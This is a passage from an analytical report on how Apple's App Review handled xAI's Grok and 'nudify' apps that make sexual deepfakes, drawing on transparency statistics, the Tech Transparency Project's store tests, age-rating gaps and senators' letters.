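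The lawmakers' questions partly explain the difference. Buck and Lee (2021) asked which policy provisions Apple had relied on to remove Parler, and requested related documents, including emails and texts. The senators who wrote about Grok mainly wanted Apple to remove the apps, although they also asked how it had evaluated them. Apple also had less to keep confidential in 2021, because it had removed Parler publicly and its private message had already leaked. It told the lawmakers that The Federalist, a conservative news site, had reported the message first and that people associated with Parler had shared it on Twitter.

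Apple's figures in the Parler letter suggest that the Grok case followed a normal basic course. In 2020, Apple rejected about 30,000 apps under guidelines 1.1.1 or 1.2 and eventually approved most of them. But few of those apps can have had as many users as Grok or caused as much harm, so the average case is a poor guide to how quickly Apple should have acted.

### Apple's yearly statistics

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, the latest in an annual series, lists 9,100,620 submissions reviewed worldwide and 2,093,244 rejected, or 23 percent. Apple attributes 151,159 rejections to the safety section of its guidelines, which includes 1.1 and 1.2. Nearly 800,000 of the rejected submissions were updates to existing apps, as Grok's were, and most of the rest were new apps, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026).

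Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025. It cited fraud for 90,608 and removed another 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps, which together account for about 98 percent of the total. It removed 360 apps under guideline 1.1.4, on sexual content, and 241 under 1.2, on user-generated content. Removing Grok under either rule would therefore have been unusual, though the figures do not include how many other developers avoided removal after a warning.

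The 2026 edition will cover the January dispute, but readers will find it practically impossible to identify. The edition will count the two rejections only as part of a total, which was about two million in 2025, and it will omit the warning unless Apple adds a category for warnings. If Apple had removed Grok, the totals would have included one more removal, without the app's name.

The categories can also mislead. Apple lists 39 apps removed in the United States after government demands in 2025, and notes in a footnote that all belonged to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The count therefore excludes ICEBlock, although Apple removed it on the day the Justice Department asked. Apple presumably counted it as an ordinary breach of the guidelines.

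### What European disclosures would have shown

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict content, and the European Commission collects those reasons in a public database. Apple's dealings with Grok probably produced no entry. Apple describes App Review as a check that comes before "any content moderation decisions", so a rejected update would not count as one, and a warning alone does not restrict content.

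Removing Grok from the store in the EU would have required an entry, and hiding it from search results most likely would have too. Apple already uses this milder step. It restricted 217 apps in the EU in the first half of 2025, and such restrictions can include suppressing an app in its charts and search. Apple could have made Grok harder to find while it waited for xAI's changes.

Apple's EU report for the first half of 2026 covers the months of the Grok dispute. The apps Apple removed in that period had 259,763,371 downloads, according to PPC Land. A similar figure for Grok would show how many people downloaded it while Apple considered it in violation, but the total excludes Grok because Apple never removed the app.

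Apple must also assess the risks of its store every year. In its August 2025 assessment, Apple rated the risk from apps intended to spread illegal material, including non-consensual images, as medium before its safeguards and low after them. This category fits a dedicated nudify app better than a general chatbot that people misuse. If Apple has kept to the same schedule, its next assessment covers the year to May 2026 and should deal with Grok, though the public version may omit confidential details.

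EU law also gives some outsiders access to more than totals. Apple's *European Digital Services Act (DSA)* page lists independent annual audits and a scheme that lets approved researchers request data to study serious risks in the EU, with protections for confidential material. A researcher could use it to ask how Apple tested Grok. The scheme is probably the best European route to the missing evidence, but it would not automatically make Apple's messages to xAI public.

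### Courts and subpoenas

The lawsuit by X and xAI might have exposed App Review's records on Grok. The companies accused Apple of slow reviews, among other things, and Apple replied that the App Store is "designed to be fair and free of bias", according to MacTech's *Federal judge blocks Elon Musk’s ridiculous lawsuit against Apple* (2026). To decide who was right, a court would have needed the dates of Grok's submissions and the reasons for each delay or rejection. X and xAI dropped their claims against Apple in September, so those records are now much less likely to become public, although some of Apple's documents could still emerge in the continuing case against OpenAI.

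xAI should have its own copies of Apple's messages. Virginia and Oregon could therefore ask for them in their lawsuits against SpaceX, without suing Apple. Lawsuits against Apple over nudify apps are another possible source. Digital Trends linked Apple's removals in July to legal action accusing it of leaving such tools in its store, but those cases might produce general evidence about App Review and nothing on Grok.

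Congress can compel disclosure by subpoena, and Apple is already under one from the House of Representatives. In March the House Judiciary Committee (2026) reminded Apple that the subpoena covers its communications with foreign governments about what the committee calls censorship, as well as Apple's internal discussion of those communications. If a foreign regulator wrote to Apple about Grok in January, the subpoena might cover that message. The subpoena does not cover Apple's ordinary correspondence with xAI, so it would not show how Apple tested the app or why Apple approved it.

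Two months after Apple wrote to three of his colleagues, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, was still asking how the company handles nudify apps. On 1 April, two weeks before NBC's report, he asked how many people Apple employs to find them, how many reports users had filed, and how many such apps it had identified and acted against (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). Acting alone, he could not compel Apple to answer. The answers could have put the Grok case in context, but he did not ask about Apple's decision on Grok.

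### Did Google answer the senators?

There is no public evidence that Google answered. Google did not immediately respond to press questions on the day of the senators' letter, according to Reuters' *Democratic senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app stores* (2026). In April, iDrop News reported that neither Google nor the senators had shared a reply.

Google may still have replied in private, as Apple did. Senate offices sometimes publish such letters. For example, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office posted one in which Google (2025) answered questions from four senators, including Wyden, about President Trump's lawsuit against YouTube. But Apple's reply about Grok stayed private for more than ten weeks, so the lack of a published letter from Google is weak evidence that it didn't reply.

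No public account describes Google warning xAI, rejecting an update or demanding a moderation plan. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) pointed out that both companies' stores still carried Grok in early December. Android users may have benefited from Apple's intervention anyway, since xAI could have met Apple's demands with server-side changes that applied to every version of Grok.

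### Does Apple's defence of its store depend on good reviews?

According to Senator Ron Wyden's office, the senators warned that inaction would undermine Apple's "claims in public and in court" that its store is safer than direct downloads. They were right that this defence depends on effective review. In its 2025 risk assessment, Apple told European regulators that checking apps before publication "already sets the App Store apart" from other online platforms. If those checks did not make people safer, Apple would find it much harder to justify limiting other ways of getting apps.

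The Grok case is mixed evidence about App Review. App Review had not prevented the abuse, but Apple then got further changes by making a threat it could not have made if everyone had downloaded Grok directly from xAI. Running the same tests on the iPhone app and Grok's website would help show whether people were safer with the app.

Apple's defence also covers more than AI images. Fraud accounts for over half of its removals, so the store could protect people from scams even if it handles sexual deepfakes badly. Even excellent app review wouldn't settle the competition dispute, because Apple could review its own store carefully and still let iPhone owners use other stores, as it already does in the EU.

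### Confidentiality and disclosure

Apple has good reasons to keep parts of App Review secret. Developers give reviewers working logins and details of unannounced features. If Apple published its test prompts for image generators, a developer could block only those prompts and leave similar ones open, and abusers could look for wording that Apple had not tried. Developers might also be less frank about weaknesses if Apple could publish their answers. In 2021 Apple called its message to Parler a "private developer communication" and noted that it had used a secure portal open only to the developer.

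None of this justifies keeping everything secret. Apple could publish the dates, rule numbers and outcome of a closed case without exposing its test requests or a developer's unreleased features. It gave Congress those details about Parler. It could limit disclosure to widely used apps with serious safety violations, rather than cover all two million rejections a year. Independent auditors could examine the tests in confidence, much as EU law allows for other parts of the store.

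Such a record would help test two opposite complaints about Apple. The senators thought it was too lenient with Grok, while xAI accused Apple of delaying its rivals' apps. If the record showed that Apple had moved quickly and applied the same standard to other developers, it would be good evidence against both complaints. Publishing it could also help xAI if xAI had fixed the app promptly, but would embarrass xAI if Apple had repeatedly found the same fault.

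Lawmakers also need this information. In November they warned Apple and other companies to crack down on apps that make nonconsensual nude images or face action by Congress, according to AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026). A law requiring app stores to review such apps would do little if existing reviews miss most violations, and Congress cannot tell whether they do from what Apple has published.

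## Does App Review stop other apps that make sexual deepfakes?

App Review stops some apps that make sexual deepfakes, but in 2026 researchers repeatedly found dozens of others with simple App Store searches. Grok was one of many that got past Apple. It was unusual in how many people used it and how many of the results it posted publicly on X. The researchers could test only the apps they found in the stores, so nobody outside the company knows how many Apple had rejected.

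### Three rounds of tests

Most of the evidence comes from the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), which Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer 'Nudify' Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) describes as the research arm of the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability. TTP investigated Apple's and Google's app stores three times in 2026.

In January, the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) searched Apple's and Google's app stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested dozens of the top results, along with dozens of apps from a list CNBC supplied. Using AI-made pictures of women who do not exist, the testers asked image and video apps to undress a clothed woman, and face-swapping apps to put her face on a nude body. They used only free features, and appear to have counted some apps without testing them because the home screens advertised templates for undressing people. Besides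 the 47 apps in Apple's store, they found 55 in Google's. Since 38 were in both, there were 64 different apps. TTP did not report how many apps it tested, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the January results.

For its April investigation, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, the Tech Transparency Project searched for seven terms on a new Apple account and tried the first ten results for each. Of the 46 different apps it found, 18, or 39 percent, could show a woman nude or scantily clad. Google's share was almost the same, at 20 of 49. These rates are for people searching for such apps with terms like "deepnude", and the rate among all AI apps is presumably much lower.

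Apple's advertisements and search suggestions also helped people find the apps. In three of the seven Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for a nudify app, which Apple had sold and placed. As the testers typed, Apple's search box suggested new phrases that led them to nine nudify apps.

In October, the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) tested what a child could get from Apple and Google for its report *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026). It created two accounts with each company for an imaginary 13-year-old American boy. It left one account with each company on the default settings. On the other, it turned on parental controls that limited the boy to apps rated suitable for 13-year-olds and required a parent to approve every download and purchase.

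TTP searched for the same 14 terms from all four accounts. Six were explicit: "nudify", "undress", "deepnude", "deepfake", "adult AI" and "AI NSFW" ("not safe for work"). The other eight were terms that anyone wanting to edit a picture might use: "face swap", "AI video generator", "AI photo to video", "AI clothes", "AI try on", "AI photo editor", "AI body editor" and "AI kiss". The testers downloaded and tried the first 15 results for each term, including advertisements. Across the four accounts, they found 135 apps that TTP classed as nudify apps.

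| Investigation | Search method | Apps found | Downloads and revenue, both stores | Apps Apple removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Terms such as "nudify", plus a list from CNBC | 47 in Apple's store, 55 in Google's | 705 million; $117 million | 28 by its own count, 27 by TTP's |
| April | Seven terms, first ten results | 18 of 46 in Apple's store, 20 of 49 in Google's | 483 million; $122 million | 15 |
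| October | 14 terms, first 15 results, four teenage accounts | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion; $3.9 billion | 28 before it received the report, according to Apple |

The increase from 64 different apps in January to 135 in October does not show that the problem doubled, because TTP used more ordinary search terms and looked further down the results. One clear improvement was that by October, Apple blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude", "deepfake" and "AI NSFW", at least on the teenage accounts. Those were five of the seven terms TTP had used in April.

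A team from Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand and found that 109, or 70 percent, could make deepfake nudes, according to a working paper described in beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026). Most of these apps present themselves as a way to make friends laugh. The result suggests that the weakness TTP found is common among ordinary-looking apps, not only those that turn up in searches for explicit words.

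### Is Grok among the 135 apps?

Sherman, a campaign director at UltraViolet, wrote in December that Apple and Google had made $3.9 billion from nudify apps "such as Grok". That figure is the apps' worldwide revenue, as estimated by the analytics firm AppMagic, not Apple and Google's share of it. If customers paid that much, the two companies together received at most about $1.2 billion, since their commission is no more than 30 percent.

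Much of that money probably had nothing to do with sexual deepfakes. The apps on October's list had earned about 32 times as much as those on April's. A few very popular photo and video editors would explain the jump, and a search for "AI photo editor" would probably find them. TTP's key findings do not sort the 135 apps by main purpose, so the number made mainly for something else is unknown. TTP's definition was also broad enough to include apps that could put someone in a bikini or lingerie but not make her nude, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026). Such an image can still humiliate the person in it, but approving a clothes-fitting app that allows swimwear is a different failure from approving one that sells pornographic templates.

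TTP's key findings do not mention Grok either, and the total may not include it, judging by TTP's earlier test of the app. In April, Grok was the first result for several of the searches, but TTP left it out of its count after finding that both the iPhone and Android versions blocked attempts to remove women's clothes from uploaded pictures.

That is some of the most direct outside evidence about the Grok app after Apple approved it, and it suggests that by spring the app refused the most explicit requests. TTP did not report how many times it tried, or whether it also asked the app to show people in bikinis or underwear. NBC's reporters were still finding milder edits like these on X.

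TTP also found Grok's technology in another developer's app, Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat, which appeared in an App Store search for "undress". The app notified users that xAI might process their pictures, and it showed a woman topless when the testers asked it to. The developer, Masaki Matsushita in Tokyo, confirmed that the app used Grok and said he had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". He then tightened the app's moderation settings, renamed it and raised its age rating from 16+ to 18+.

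So a request that the Grok app refused could succeed through another app that used the same company's AI. Matsushita's fix suggests that he controlled at least some of the filtering. If so, xAI could have satisfied Apple about its own app without changing what other developers' apps allowed. Apple would have to check each of those apps separately.

### Features that appear after approval

Apple's October rules target bait-and-switch apps. On 2 November, *WIRED* used research by Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics to describe the largest known example, a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026). Many posed as everyday services such as language tutors and workout coaches.

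One of the apps, Viefur, offered to turn photographs of pets into portraits of animals in human form, and sold 130 digital coins for about $4. Bouchaud explained how apps in the network chose what to display:

1. A person downloads the app, sometimes after clicking an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram.
2. The app contacts a server and sends it the person's language, a unique identifier and information about where the person came from.
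3. The server tells the app whether to show the ordinary version or the explicit one. Arriving from an associated advertisement appears to be one trigger for the explicit version.
4. The explicit version loads from the web. It offers dozens of pornographic templates into which people can insert someone's photograph, including scenes of sexual violence.

An App Review employee who opened Viefur without clicking the advertisement would probably have seen only the pet portraits. Checking the app again a month later would not have helped unless the reviewer clicked the advertisement first, as a customer would. To find such apps reliably, Apple would have to watch the advertisements, look for connections between developers, or get information from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

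Apple removed 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). The larger figure of almost 400 includes web domains, as Gangwar (2026) also makes clear in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, and covers Google's store too, so it is not a count of the apps Apple left in place. In a letter to Meta that Senator Wyden's office (2026) published, the senators wrote that AI Forensics had documented 444 connected applications and linked them to more than 84,000 advertisements since January. None of these figures shows how many of the apps were in Apple's store at once.

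Not all the apps TTP found got through review by hiding features. In April, testers typed "remove all clothes" into an editing box in one of them, Best Body AI, and the app complied. A reviewer could have typed the same words. The app may have refused such requests during review and its developer may have loosened the filter later. TTP cannot rule this out, because it tested apps only after Apple had approved them. But some developers seem not to have checked whether their apps allowed such edits. The Istanbul company behind a face-swapping app that Apple was advertising told TTP it was "not previously aware of this specific scenario" and had added safeguards.

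Grok resembles Best Body AI more than Viefur because xAI never hid its image editing. Reviewers would need to try forbidden requests, and keep trying them after approval, to catch apps like these.

### Age ratings that depend on the developer

Apple and Google mostly set an app's age rating from the developer's description of it. A developer who leaves out a sexual feature, or doesn't know that the app's AI can produce nudity, can therefore get the app rated as suitable for children. Parental controls rely on the same rating, so they let the app through.

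This had produced some very low age ratings by January. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps* quotes TTP as finding that Apple listed some of the apps as suitable for children of four or nine. One was DreamFace, rated 9+ in Apple's store, which made a video of a clothed woman dancing topless when TTP asked it to. In April, 31 of the apps TTP found in the two stores were rated suitable for minors.

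The October accounts were a test of whether parental controls made up for this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, Apple's controls let through 24 apps on its restricted account and Google's let through 51. Apple did better, but TTP considered all 24 of those apps unsuitable for anyone.

It is less clear whether the requirement for a parent's approval worked. Bot Mutiny wrote that neither company required or suggested a parent's sign-off for any of the apps. TTP made the narrower claim that neither company required or suggested parental controls while TTP was setting up the accounts. Even if the approval step did work, a parent would have seen an app rated suitable for a 13-year-old and had little reason to refuse.

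TTP also found that apps kept working on the test phones after Apple or Google removed them from the stores, so a teenager who had already installed one could keep using it.

### Apple's reply

Apple declined to comment on TTP's first two investigations, apart from telling CNBC about the January removals. It responded to the third with two statements. In the first, which TTP printed in October, Apple said it prohibits nudify apps and removes developers who add such features after App Review, "a malicious tactic known as bait-and-switch". TTP had contacted Apple three days before the company announced its October rule changes.

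Apple gave a longer answer on 18 November, after the three senators wrote again. MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over 'nudify' apps on the App Store* (2026) summarised the statement, which the Guardian had reported. Apple restated its ban and its point about bait-and-switch. It said it had removed 28 of the apps in TTP's report before receiving it, and had taken immediate action against any others that broke its rules. It also said the researchers had used older software without its current safeguards, which include expanded parental controls and more detailed age ratings.

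The ban is easy to confirm from Apple's published rules. TTP never disputed it, and its complaint was that Apple did not enforce it.

The 28 removals, which are separate from the 28 Apple announced in January, could be its best evidence because they would show that it can find such apps without a list from outsiders. TTP observed that removed apps still worked on its phones, which gives the claim some support because it means that some apps disappeared from the stores during the investigation. But the statement, as MacDailyNews reported it, did not name the apps or give dates. If Apple published the names and dates, anyone with a historical record of the store could check them. Apple would also need to explain how it found the apps, because a complaint from a user or another researcher could have prompted the removals.

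Even if the claim is true, the apps were in the store long enough for TTP to download them. It is also unclear what share of the Apple apps the 28 represent, because the total of 135 covers both companies.

Apple's point about older software could explain some of the results for the restricted account, because newer parental controls might have blocked some of the 24 apps. TTP or anyone else could check this by repeating the test on a current iPhone. But the point does not explain why Apple approved the apps or left them in its store, since those decisions don't depend on a phone's software. A more detailed rating system will not help much if developers still supply the answers and nobody checks them.

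The bait-and-switch explanation fits the network that *WIRED* described. Outsiders can't tell how many of the apps TTP identified fit it without Apple's records of what each app did during review.

Apple made at least 62 app removals in 2026 after outsiders supplied evidence: 28 in January, 15 in April and 19 after *WIRED*'s investigation. This suggests that Apple relies heavily on journalists and researchers, though the count could exaggerate that reliance because Apple's own discoveries usually do not make the news. Its yearly statistics suggest that it also acts in cases that get no press coverage.

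### Pressure from officials

In a letter of 1 April, Senator Jon Ossoff asked Apple to respond by 1 May. Besides the questions about staff and numbers of apps, he asked about nudify services that let people log in with their Apple accounts (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026). Such a service can operate entirely on the web, where Apple has no app to review, and still depend on Apple for logins. He also asked what training employees receive and whether Apple treats apps that people have used to make images of children differently from those used only on adults. On 30 July, in *Letter to Apple re app age limits* (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026), he asked about Apple's policies on age limits and how it enforces them, and requested answers by 21 August. TTP tested Apple's age limits for weaknesses two months later.

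On 16 July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent cease-and-desist letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). The headline of Tate's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026) calls this an order, but a cease-and-desist letter is a demand backed by the threat of a lawsuit, and only a court can order a company to comply. Apple still responded quickly, removing several of the apps by 18 July, according to Digital Trends. Chiu had named particular apps and could sue, while the senators could only ask Apple to act.

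In August 2025, 47 state and territory attorneys general wrote to technology and financial companies about nonconsensual sexual material, Sherman writes. On 19 May 2026, a coalition of 55 groups led by UltraViolet Action asked attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google themselves, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation in the coalition. More than 12,000 people signed a follow-up letter in November.

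The campaigners are optimistic mainly because state attorneys general reached a $17 billion settlement with Meta in August. UltraViolet's *Sign the Letter to AGs* argues that officials who beat Meta are the right people to take on the app stores. But Meta runs its own social networks, while Apple distributes apps that other companies make, and Apple would no doubt argue that those companies are responsible. A state would have a stronger case if it focused on Apple's own conduct, such as selling advertisements for nudify apps, taking a commission and promising parents a safe store. Virginia and Oregon have sued SpaceX over Grok, but not Apple. Sherman was still calling for action against the app stores on 3 December.

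### What the senators asked in November

Senators Wyden, Markey and Luján wrote to Apple, Google and Meta on 18 November and asked for answers by 9 December. In January they had wanted two named apps removed, but this time they asked about App Review as a whole. In a passage that Wyden's office quoted, they wrote that the findings raised questions about Apple's and Google's "ability to identify repeat offenders, disrupt coordinated networks, and monitor apps after approval". They also asked how the companies vet AI image tools and enforce age limits, according to MacDailyNews, and warned that the companies could be profiting from the abuse.

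Apple's January letter offers limited help with these questions. Its account of Apple's dealings with xAI partly explains how Apple vets AI tools, but the quoted passages do not describe the tests or any checks after approval. They also do not cover age ratings or commission. The letter barely addresses repeat offenders or networks of developers because it concerned two apps from one well-known company.

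The January procedure would also work badly against the network that *WIRED* exposed. xAI had good reason to negotiate because it had a famous product to protect, but a developer with dozens of disposable apps can ignore a request for a moderation plan, lose one app and submit another under a new name. The senators' question about repeat offenders is therefore more useful than another request to remove particular apps.

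Apple's answers to the questions senators asked Meta would reveal far more about App Review than its account of Grok did. Senator Wyden's office published a letter asking Meta for yearly totals of rejected and removed advertisements since 2022, and for the number of cases Meta itself had found. The senators also asked whether Meta's reviewers examine paid features, content that loads from elsewhere, and features that appear only after installation.

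The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them. The senators wrote that the law had not stopped the spread of ads for apps that make such images. They told Meta that its answers would help them examine whether the law needs to go further.

They may soon have more power to insist on answers. Sherman notes that Democrats won control of the Senate in November's elections and will be able to call hearings as the majority. Apple has until 9 December to reply.
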